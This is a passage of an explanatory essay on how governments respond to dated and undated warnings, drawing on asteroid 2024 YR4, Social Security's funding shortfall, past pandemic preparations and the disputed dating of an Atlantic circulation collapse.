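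The observations left a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day, which could have affected satellites orbiting the Earth. Most astronomers thought they would have to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but one team found two brief opportunities to use the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). On 5 March, NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface, and again explained that the measurements had improved and the orbit had not changed. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reported that the team also ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

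Officials took these steps because of the probability of impact, not the date. They had known the same date when the probability was 0.5%, and they issued no warning then. The date meant they had time to wait. Telescopes would give a better estimate within weeks, and nearly eight years remained to build a spacecraft if an impact looked likely. The government in the sea wall example did not have this reason to delay, because it learned nothing by waiting. But 2024 YR4 is an easy case. The response mostly required telescope time, so we can't tell whether governments would have paid for a mission to deflect it.

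### Social Security's last-minute rescue in 1983

Social Security pays pensions mainly from a tax on current workers' wages. It also has reserves from years when its income exceeded its costs. If the reserves run out, the programme can pay only what it receives, so benefits fall automatically unless Congress changes the law.

The system's trustees publish a new estimate of that date every year. In June 2026 they moved it three months earlier, to the last quarter of 2032, according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). From then on the retirement fund's income would cover only 78% of benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). If Congress let the fund share the reserves of the separate disability fund, the money would last until 2034, and the cut would be 17% instead of 22%, according to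 the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

Few warnings are as specific and reliable as this one. The forecast comes from an official source and gives the year and the size of the loss, and the date has barely moved since the previous report. The system's costs have exceeded its total income every year since 2021, so its reserves are already shrinking, but Congress has still not closed the gap.

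Congress did act in a similar crisis, but only just in time. In the early 1980s pensions rose with inflation faster than tax revenue rose with wages, and in late 1982 the retirement fund had to borrow from the disability and hospital insurance funds. Even with those loans, it could not have paid all pensions on time from about July 1983. A bipartisan commission led by the economist Alan Greenspan reported in January 1983, and President Reagan signed the reform on 20 April. The law brought forward planned tax increases, delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months and taxed some benefits for the first time. It also raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but only for people born in 1938 or later, who were 45 or younger at the time.

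Congress has found it easier to rescue the disability fund. When that fund was running low in earlier years, Congress let it borrow or gave it part of the retirement fund's tax revenue, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). The warning was similar, but moving money between funds meant nobody immediately had to pay more tax or accept a smaller pension. That option is much less useful now, because combining the funds would postpone the retirement fund's shortfall by only about two years.

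### Why a date moved banks but not Congress

The three threats differ in much more than how certain their dates were:

| | Year 2000 bug | Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the response | About $100 billion in the US | Mostly telescope time | Higher taxes or lower pensions for millions of people |
| Who pays | Mostly the organisation at risk | Space agencies and observatories | Workers or pensioners |
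| Who would be blamed for doing nothing | The bank or agency whose computers failed | Space agencies and governments | Whoever is in office when pensions fall |
| Lead time | Several years | Years for a space mission | Months for a new law, decades for gradual changes |

Congress has little reason to treat 2032 as urgent in 2026 because it can change a tax rate within months, whereas a bank that began checking its programs in December 1999 would have been too late. But the longer Congress waits, the harsher the remedy has to be. To keep paying full pensions from the end of 2032 through higher revenue alone, the retirement fund would suddenly need about 28% more income (100 divided by 78). A rise in the retirement age like the one in 1983 would take far too long to help.

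Blame probably matters even more. A member of Congress who votes for higher taxes or lower pensions upsets voters immediately, and may have left office by the time anyone benefits. If Congress does nothing, the cut happens without a vote. But as the deadline approaches, voters whose pensions are about to fall will blame the people in office. In 1983 the commission also let both parties share responsibility for an unpopular law.

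The senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, so they are the first whose terms include the expected depletion date. If officials mainly respond to disasters they expect to face in office, these senators should press for reform sooner than colleagues whose terms end in 2029 or 2031. Comparing the two groups would be a modest test, since senators who plan to run again also have to think beyond their current term.

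### What voters reward

Officials might still prepare early if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters did so in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal disaster spending with the vote share of the president's party in each county, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national trends.

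Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, giving it about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training, had no detectable effect on the vote. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

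This imbalance was costly if their other estimate is right. They calculated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Other researchers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is quite uncertain. The paper's standard error for the $7 estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $1.60 to $13. Even the low end would justify the spending. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project might do less good.

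Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. They found no detectable reward for relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. People seem to notice money that they receive themselves. Uncertainty about timing, such as not knowing when the next flood will test a new embankment, can't explain why voters didn't reward debris removal, because debris is cleared after a disaster that everybody has just seen.

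*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the common conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor running for re-election. Spending more on prevention helped the governor about three times as much as spending more on relief, even though respondents were told that the money came from higher taxes and cuts to other programmes.

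People can approve of prevention in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters had approved nine of the 11 disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to them since 1990, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures from state legislatures. The sample is small, and politicians may have held some of the votes soon after a disaster, when support was high. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that voters dislike paying for prevention.

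The two studies can both be right. Survey respondents knew what the governor had spent, whereas most voters in a real election have probably never heard of the flood defences their government paid for. Officials may also misjudge what voters want. American state legislators tend to believe that the public cares more about relief than preparedness, but Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public is equally interested in both.

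Doubts about whether preparation works may matter too. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, to choose between imaginary parliamentary candidates. They favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparations had reduced the damage, they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief. These voters knew roughly when to expect a flood, since the rains come between November and January, but they were still sceptical of preparation until they heard that it had worked.

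## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19

Influenza is seasonal, like the floods in Malawi, so in 1976 American health officials had something close to a date for a pandemic. Their warning led to action within weeks. Later pandemic warnings gave no date, and governments spent generously in response to some and did very little about others. Nearly all of this evidence concerns officials and their scientific advisers.

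### The swine influenza programme of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with influenza. One refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and three others had caught swine influenza. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) puts the camp's population at about 19,000. Doctors looked for similar cases elsewhere in New Jersey, in other army camps and abroad, and found none.

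Many specialists were expecting a pandemic anyway. On 13 February the New York Times published an article by the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who wrote that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next was due around 1979. Two equal gaps are even weaker evidence than the Parkfield series. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* leaves 1946 out of its list of twentieth-century pandemics, which reduces the pattern to a single gap of 11 years.

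In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed how officials went from an outbreak at Fort Dix to a national vaccination programme. CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March 1976. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not share these figures with each other. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine, which meant ordering huge numbers of hens' eggs within about two weeks. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

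The warning became stronger as it moved up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC director, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza that winter. Days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that this went far beyond what the advisers believed. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that it would be as severe as the 1918 pandemic was also 2%, the chance of both was one in 2,500.

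Sencer described the choice as "go or no go" and asked for a single decision to make the vaccine and give it to everyone. He had a medical reason, since people need two weeks to become immune after an injection and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. But his memo also made it hard for President Ford's staff to refuse, because they expected it to leak if they did. Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was and learned that the probability was unknown. He considered a missed pandemic much worse than a false alarm, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too small to spend money on.

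On 24 March Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". He signed the funding into law on 15 April, nine weeks after the laboratory result.

The quick response to the dated warning in 1976 is weaker evidence for the thesis than it appears, because influenza has a season every year and the manufacturers would have needed their eggs by spring in any year. The difference in 1976 was a new virus that had infected hundreds of people and resembled the one officials feared most. Several of them had grown up with their parents' stories about 1918, and Mathews gave Ford a new history of that pandemic.

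### What the false alarm cost

Vaccinations began on 1 October, about three months later than planned, mainly because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Congress solved this in a week by passing a law on legal claims. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that the bill would have stalled without Legionnaires' disease, a mysterious illness that had just killed people in Philadelphia and that many at first mistook for swine influenza. If they are right, a visible outbreak influenced Congress more than the approach of winter did.

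In late November doctors in Minnesota began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. The early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about seven times as likely, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. By January the estimate had risen to 11 times. The risk was still only about one case in 105,000 vaccinations and one death in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths among the more than 40 million people vaccinated. In a pandemic, officials would probably have accepted that risk. But that autumn doctors had found only one case of swine influenza they could not trace directly to pigs, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

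Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have set a trigger for vaccination. The government would have made and stored the vaccine, and started vaccinating only after a second outbreak of an agreed size. CDC staff had rejected storage because they thought the virus would spread faster than the vaccine. They may have been right about the first few weeks, since even the state officials who favoured waiting said they would need up to two months to plan and vaccinate. But pandemics can come in several waves, and Alexander argued that vaccinating people during the first would still protect many of them from the later ones. Kilbourne never accepted this, and still defended his call for immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Alexander's plan seems better given that the odds of a pandemic were 20% or less and the vaccine had an untested side effect, because it would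 have kept most of the protection and exposed nobody to the vaccine unless the virus came back.

The news that Sencer had lost his job came out in February 1977 during a public meeting about influenza vaccine, and reporters assumed the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, was punishing him for the programme. His colleagues were appalled. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion. They expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine.

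That was a prediction, and their research ended in March 1978. They also admitted that nobody had good information about the effect on the wider public. Whatever the damage was, it did not stop Congress from paying for a much larger influenza programme 29 years later.

### Avian influenza in 2005

By 2005 the H5N1 strain of avian influenza had spread through poultry in much of Asia and reached Europe. It had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Nobody knew whether or when that would change.

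On 1 November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and by the middle of 2006 Congress had provided about $6.1 billion. The money was for mostly lasting measures, namely antiviral drugs, emergency supplies and new ways of making vaccines. This is one of the clearest cases against the thesis, since the government responded to an undated warning by spending about 45 times as much as Ford had requested, before adjusting for inflation.

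Some people did try to supply a date. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a July 2005 New York Times article suggesting that the world "may be due for another" pandemic because 37 years had passed since the last one. Kilbourne had made the same mistake in 1976. Hurricane Katrina, which had embarrassed the government two months before Bush's request, probably mattered more, as did the history of the 1918 pandemic that he had been reading that summer.

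The preparations proved harder to maintain than to start. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, the national stockpile distributed about 85 million respirator masks. The government never replaced most of them, and the stockpile held about 12 million when COVID-19 arrived. The lack of a date may do more harm to upkeep than to initial funding. Congress has to approve the first large payment only once, often while people are frightened, but somebody has to defend the upkeep every year, and in most years cutting it has no visible consequences.

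### The warnings of 2019

Governments received several more pandemic warnings in the year before COVID-19. The most prominent was the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019), which warned in September of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up this board of politicians and experts after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. At the report's launch, WHO's director-general said the next influenza pandemic was "a matter of when, not whether", according to WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019).

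Two exercises simulated the same danger. In Crimson Contagion, the US health department and 12 states practised responding to a fictional influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. In Event 201, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners simulated a coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people in 18 months.

| Warning | What it said about timing | What it asked for | What followed |
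|---|---|---|---|
| Avian influenza, 2005 | No date | Vaccine production, antiviral drugs, stockpiles | About $6.1 billion from Congress |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | No date | Clearer leadership, funding and supplies | COVID-19 about four months later |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, September 2019 | No date for the pandemic, but a deadline of September 2020 for progress | National plans with budgets, $100 million a year for WHO's emergency fund, earlier triggers | COVID-19 about three months later |
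| Event 201, October 2019 | No date | Larger stockpiles, joint plans with companies | COVID-19 about two months later |

The board couldn't say when a pandemic would come, so it gave each of its seven requests signs of progress that anyone could check a year later. This is a sensible way to write an undated warning, but nobody will know whether it would have worked, because COVID-19 broke out within the year and had killed about a million people by the end of September 2020. No government could have built much in the three months before the outbreak. We can therefore learn little from the 2019 warnings about whether a missing date stops officials from acting.

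### Unfunded plans and the wrong disease

The decade before 2019 is a better test because governments had time to act. The board reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels had made after the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all.

Countries lacked capacity and money more than they lacked plans. By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 of them had worked out the cost. But only a third of countries had the capacities that international rules required, and poorer countries were struggling to pay for them. The G7 governments had promised four times to help 76 countries but had never checked whether they were keeping that promise. A date for the next pandemic might have brought in some of the missing money. It would probably have made little difference for the poorest countries,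 because a health ministry that cannot provide care for newborn babies has no spare money to prepare for a pandemic in any year.

A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although it had money, a plan and a time window. In 2015 its National Risk Register put the chance of a severe influenza pandemic within five years at between one in 20 and one in two. The government wrote a strategy for such a pandemic in 2011 and tested its response in a large exercise in 2016. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so officials had not planned for mass testing or large-scale quarantine. If officials had known in 2015 that a pandemic would begin in early 2020, they might simply have bought more influenza drugs. South Korea was better prepared for a coronavirus because it had suffered an outbreak of one, MERS, in 2015.

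Not all governments acted once the danger was close, either. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when the virus had already reached more than a dozen countries. Governments then had to judge whether it would spread widely within weeks, and many still waited until March. The independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. The lack of a date can't explain that delay, but officials did face the prospect of closing schools and businesses, a much bigger obstacle than the price of masks.

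### The chance of a pandemic in a term of office

Someone warning of a pandemic can still give a probability without knowing the date. Marani, Katul and colleagues estimated one from four centuries of records in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and used 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate how common intense ones are. They excluded later epidemics from this estimate because vaccines and new treatments changed the course of many of them.

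They found that the probability falls slowly as intensity rises. Among severe epidemics, one that is ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. They combined this pattern with the number of epidemics that began each year between 2000 and 2019 to get the average time between events of a given intensity today. If the hazard rate is constant, their results convert into the chance of at least one such pandemic in a four-year term or in a lifetime of 100 years:

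| Intensity | Average interval | Chance per year | Chance in a four-year term | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as recorded by mid-2021 | 59 years | 1.7% | 6.6% | 82% |
| COVID-19 if nobody had tried to slow it | 209 years | 0.5% | 1.9% | 38% |
| The 1918 pandemic | 400 years | 0.25% | 1.0% | 22% |

The chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 during a president's four-year term is about 7%, but a child born this year will probably live through one.

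These figures are less precise than they look. Marani and colleagues give a range of 55 to 64 years for the first interval, but that range accounts only for errors in the historical records, not for the possibility that modern medicine has changed the pattern. Official counts also missed many COVID-19 deaths. The risk may be growing too. If new diseases begin to emerge three times as often, as Marani and colleagues think possible, the chance in the second row rises to about 5.6% per term and 76% per lifetime.

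An average interval is also easy to misread as a schedule. Kilbourne should not have expected a pandemic in 1979, and nobody should expect the next one in 2079 just because the last began 59 years earlier.

Even the lowest of these probabilities justifies some spending. The World Bank has estimated that a pandemic like the one in 1918 would cost the modern economy about $3 trillion. At a probability of 0.25% a year, the expected loss is $7.5 billion a year, not counting the value of the lives lost. The $100 million a year that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board wanted for WHO's emergency fund would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 1.3%.

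### Whether experience replaced the missing date

Governments spent enormous sums responding to COVID-19 but have been less willing to fund preparation for the next pandemic, even though the danger is no longer hypothetical. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, and Congress did not provide it. More than a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by then, yet his request fared far worse than President Bush's had in 2005, when H5N1 had killed no Americans. Biden asked for much more money, and Congress had already spent trillions on the pandemic and was divided over how the government had handled it. The result also fits the evidence that American voters reward politicians for relief but not for preparedness.

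International funding rose, but not by enough. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in outside funding to prepare. A new Pandemic Fund awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. Since then the United States has left WHO, and in August 2025 its health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type companies had developed fastest against COVID-19. The health secretary distrusted the technology, so knowing the date of the next pandemic might not have changed his decision.

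The main diplomatic result is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, WHO reports. Countries cannot join it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they hand over virus samples, and countries with large drug industries are wary of giving such guarantees.

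Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. The following month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish the annex. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). That month's talks came just before a UN meeting on pandemics, as WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) notes, but ended without consensus. Negotiators had not settled which pathogens the annex should cover, or whether to leave out influenza. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

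Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that the French ambassador Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks in November. The member states now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Unlike the Year 2000 deadline, this one can move again, because nothing happens to a government that misses it. If the negotiators knew that a pandemic would begin in 2028, they would probably compromise sooner. This is one of the few cases where the lack of a date plausibly causes delay, although the dispute over vaccines would remain even if the date were known.

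Governments have finished one reform, amending the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and containing outbreaks. The amendments came into force in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them. The United States rejected them. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the international emergency that WHO declared in January 2020. WHO's director-general can declare one for a disease that is already an international emergency. The disease must need a stronger international response, and it must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so.

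The words "high risk" allow the director-general to act before the damage is done. But the conditions leave a lot to judgment, so governments can argue about whether a disease meets them. The new level is also supposed to start vaccine sharing, but it can't do this on its own yet because the sharing depends on the unfinished annex.

### An insurance scheme that paid late

The World Bank had already tried a trigger that required no judgment. After donors took months to raise money to fight Ebola in 2014, it created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay the poorest countries quickly in the next large outbreak. In 2017 it sold bonds and similar contracts worth up to $425 million. Investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. Donors helped pay the interest through insurance premiums.

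For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the main conditions were these:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries that borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in those countries were growing exponentially.

China reported the first cases to WHO on 31 December 2019. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a waiting period, counted from that day, that ruled out any payment before 24 March 2020, however fast the virus spread. The outbreak met the last condition for payment on 31 March, but the company that checked the figures needed another two weeks of data and reported in mid-April. On 27 April, 88 days after WHO declared an emergency, the facility's governing body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million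 each. The last of the money did not arrive until September.

The World Bank says the money came early for the poorest countries, because they had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions. But countries with few laboratories report few cases, and deaths come weeks after infection, so a trigger that counts deaths reflects how far the disease had spread weeks earlier. Oddly, the growth condition also made a payment less likely if a country acted early and slowed the outbreak.

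The scheme was a reasonable financial deal. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* notes that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility. The strict conditions also kept premiums down, since investors would have charged more for insurance that paid out sooner and more often. But those conditions defeated the scheme's purpose, which was to pay quickly. It had already drawn criticism for failing to pay in earlier outbreaks, according to Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux*. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people died in any second country.

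The same facility also had a smaller cash fund, which a committee could release without waiting for a fixed number of deaths. The fund paid $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks, and each payment went out within days of approval. On 3 March 2020, four weeks before the COVID-19 outbreak met the insurance's conditions, the World Bank announced up to $14 billion in emergency support from its other money, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020). This was about 70 times what the insurance eventually paid. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired that July.

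## Climate tipping points and climate deadlines

A pandemic can begin in any year, but a climate tipping point should come closer as the world warms. In principle, scientists could monitor a system and estimate when it will tip. In 2023 two researchers tried this for the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation and estimated that it would tip around the middle of this century. Other scientists have since argued that the data cannot support any date. Most of the evidence in this section concerns scientists and the public, but the last two cases concern officials.

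The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The change usually reinforces itself. For example, the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. The salt makes the water heavy enough to sink when it cools. Rain and melting ice dilute the salty water, which weakens the current. A weaker current brings less salt north, which weakens it further. A collapse could make northern Europe much colder and disrupt the Amazon's wet and dry seasons, according to the news site Grist.

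### How two researchers calculated a date

Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. To get a longer record, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the northern Atlantic, which receives less heat when the current weakens. They subtracted twice the global average change in sea temperature, because they thought global warming was about twice as strong in that region.

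They then looked for what physicists call critical slowing down. A marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a knock. If the bowl becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to return and wanders further. In a temperature record, this appears as larger swings (higher variance) and months that more closely resemble the month before (higher autocorrelation).

Their model is the simplest equation for a system that can tip in this way:

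dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

Here X is the strength of the circulation, σ dB represents random disturbances such as weather, and A and m are constants. λ is the pressure on the system, which starts below zero and rises at a constant rate. When λ reaches zero, the stable state disappears and the circulation collapses. Until then, disturbances fade at a rate of 2√(A|λ|), so recovery slows as λ approaches zero. The variance γ² grows at the same time, and is related to λ by A|λ| = (σ²/4γ²)². Researchers can therefore estimate how far the system is from collapse by measuring how much the temperature varies.

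Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that A|λ| was 2.34 per year squared in 1924, when the decline seemed to begin. A straight line through the later values reaches zero in 2057. In 1924, about two-thirds of a disturbance would have faded within four months. By 2020, according to the same line, the same amount of fading took more than seven months.

A second method, which fitted the whole equation to the monthly data, gave a collapse date of 2065. The uncertainty estimate came from 1,000 temperature records simulated with the fitted equation. The middle 95% of the collapse dates estimated from these records ran from 2037 to 2109.

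The journal first published a different range, 2025 to 2095, in July 2023. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had given 2034 to 2128 in a preprint that April. They later found a coding error, and fixing it moved the estimate by eight years. They explained this in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, an archive of updated code from September 2024, and the journal published their *Author Correction* (2025) the following August. An official who read the article when it came out would have learned that the collapse might be less than two years away, but two years later the earliest date in the range was 2037.

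Both methods assume that the pressure on the AMOC will keep growing as it has since 1924. Unlike the date of an earthquake, the date of the collapse is therefore something people can change. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen wanted governments to do so by cutting emissions quickly. If governments succeeded, the collapse might never come and the warning would look like a false alarm.

### Why other scientists rejected the date

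Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on a system that cannot tip. They simulated 10,000 records from it, adding a downward trend and disturbances that became more persistent over time. The method produced a collapse date for every record, even though no collapse would ever come. Its equation assumes a collapse, so it can only estimate when one will happen and cannot test whether one will.

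Gaps in the temperature record also make the predicted date uncertain. Nineteenth-century ships measured only parts of the ocean, so the scientists who compile the records have to estimate the rest. In the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, these estimates smooth out some of the early swings, so the variance seems to grow partly because the measurements improved. With another standard dataset, the same method put the collapse after the year 3000. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in the observations, the possible outcomes ranged from a collapse in 2050 to no collapse at all.

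They also objected to the straight line, because carbon dioxide's warming effect would keep growing at its past pace only in an extreme scenario where governments do nothing about emissions and the world economy burns more and more fossil fuel.

Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) challenged the equation itself in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*. They added a term that allows either a collapse or a smooth decline, depending on the data. The new equation fitted the record at least as well as the old one, and its best fit was a gradual weakening with no collapse. When they applied the original method to records simulated from this version, it gave dates clustered around the middle of this century, much like the date it had given for the real ocean.

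They found problems with the "95%" as well. A 95% procedure should produce a range that contains the true date in at least 95 of 100 trials, whatever the true date is. When Morr and colleagues simulated a collapse in the year 3924, the original procedure almost never produced a range that included it. Their improved version did so 45% of the time. Much of the apparent precision came from a penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had added to stop the constant A from becoming very small. Changing or removing it makes the range far wider:

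| Calculation | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, preprint of April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected article | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, same equation, milder assumption about A | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues, same equation, no penalty, improved code | Not given | 2042–5108 |
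| Morr and colleagues, equation that allows a smooth decline | No collapse | None |

The third row comes from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's own check. They judged that it did not change their overall conclusion, but a 58-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone planning around the date.

If the original equation is right, weaker assumptions about A barely change the early end of the range but push the late end out by centuries. A cautious government might care mostly about the early end. But this table can't be used to estimate the chance of a collapse by 2060, because an equation without a collapse fits the data just as well.

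The critics reject the dated warning of an AMOC collapse but still support an undated one. Morr and colleagues accept that the AMOC might collapse and do not dispute that it has already become less stable. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that detecting a loss of stability takes fewer assumptions than dating a collapse, and that the loss remains significant in several different records.

Even the undated warning is open to some doubt. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses other explanations for the same statistical signs. Morr and colleagues also report that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's temperature record no longer shows significant signs of slowing once they correct its area weighting and exclude places covered by sea ice.

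### The scientific position in 2026

Climate models consistently project that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will weaken until 2100. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026), the IPCC's latest assessment found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the newest generation of models, but the IPCC was less confident than in earlier assessments that a collapse would not happen.

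*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) compares the slowing in observations with the slowing in models. The two match only when the simulated world has warmed beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that the real current is less stable than the simulated one and could tip much earlier.

Scientists can estimate a temperature threshold instead of a date, but the range for the AMOC is too wide to plan around. A widely used estimate puts the threshold at 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, doubt that a fixed threshold exists. In their climate model, the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C when carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide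 rose faster. The speed of warming mattered more than the temperature, apparently because slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust.

Chance may also play a part. In at least one climate model, the AMOC collapses in some runs but not in others with identical emissions. If the real ocean behaves like this, better measurements would improve estimates of the probability of collapse but could never give a date. *Predicting tipping points* (September 2026) questions whether anyone can anticipate such large changes with current knowledge.

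Part of the confusion comes from the word "point". Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, explain that a system can tip long after it crosses a threshold, or cross one briefly and recover. It can also tip without crossing any threshold in the forcing, if the forcing changes fast enough. They propose defining a tipping event rather than a tipping point. A tipping event is a lasting change, driven by a self-amplifying process, that is out of proportion to its cause. The new state must last at least as long as the change itself took. This rule is sensible for scientists, but it means that nobody can confirm a tipping event until well after it has happened, so officials could not use it as a trigger.

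### Whether tipping points move people to act

The date attracted media attention. *The climate scientist's dilemma* (Harmsen, 2023) reports that the two authors had spoken to more than 70 journalists soon after their article appeared. The New York Times called first, and television stations as far apart as Atlanta and Auckland wanted interviews. Browning's date for New Madrid had attracted similar coverage, but the number of interviews shows only that dates interest editors.

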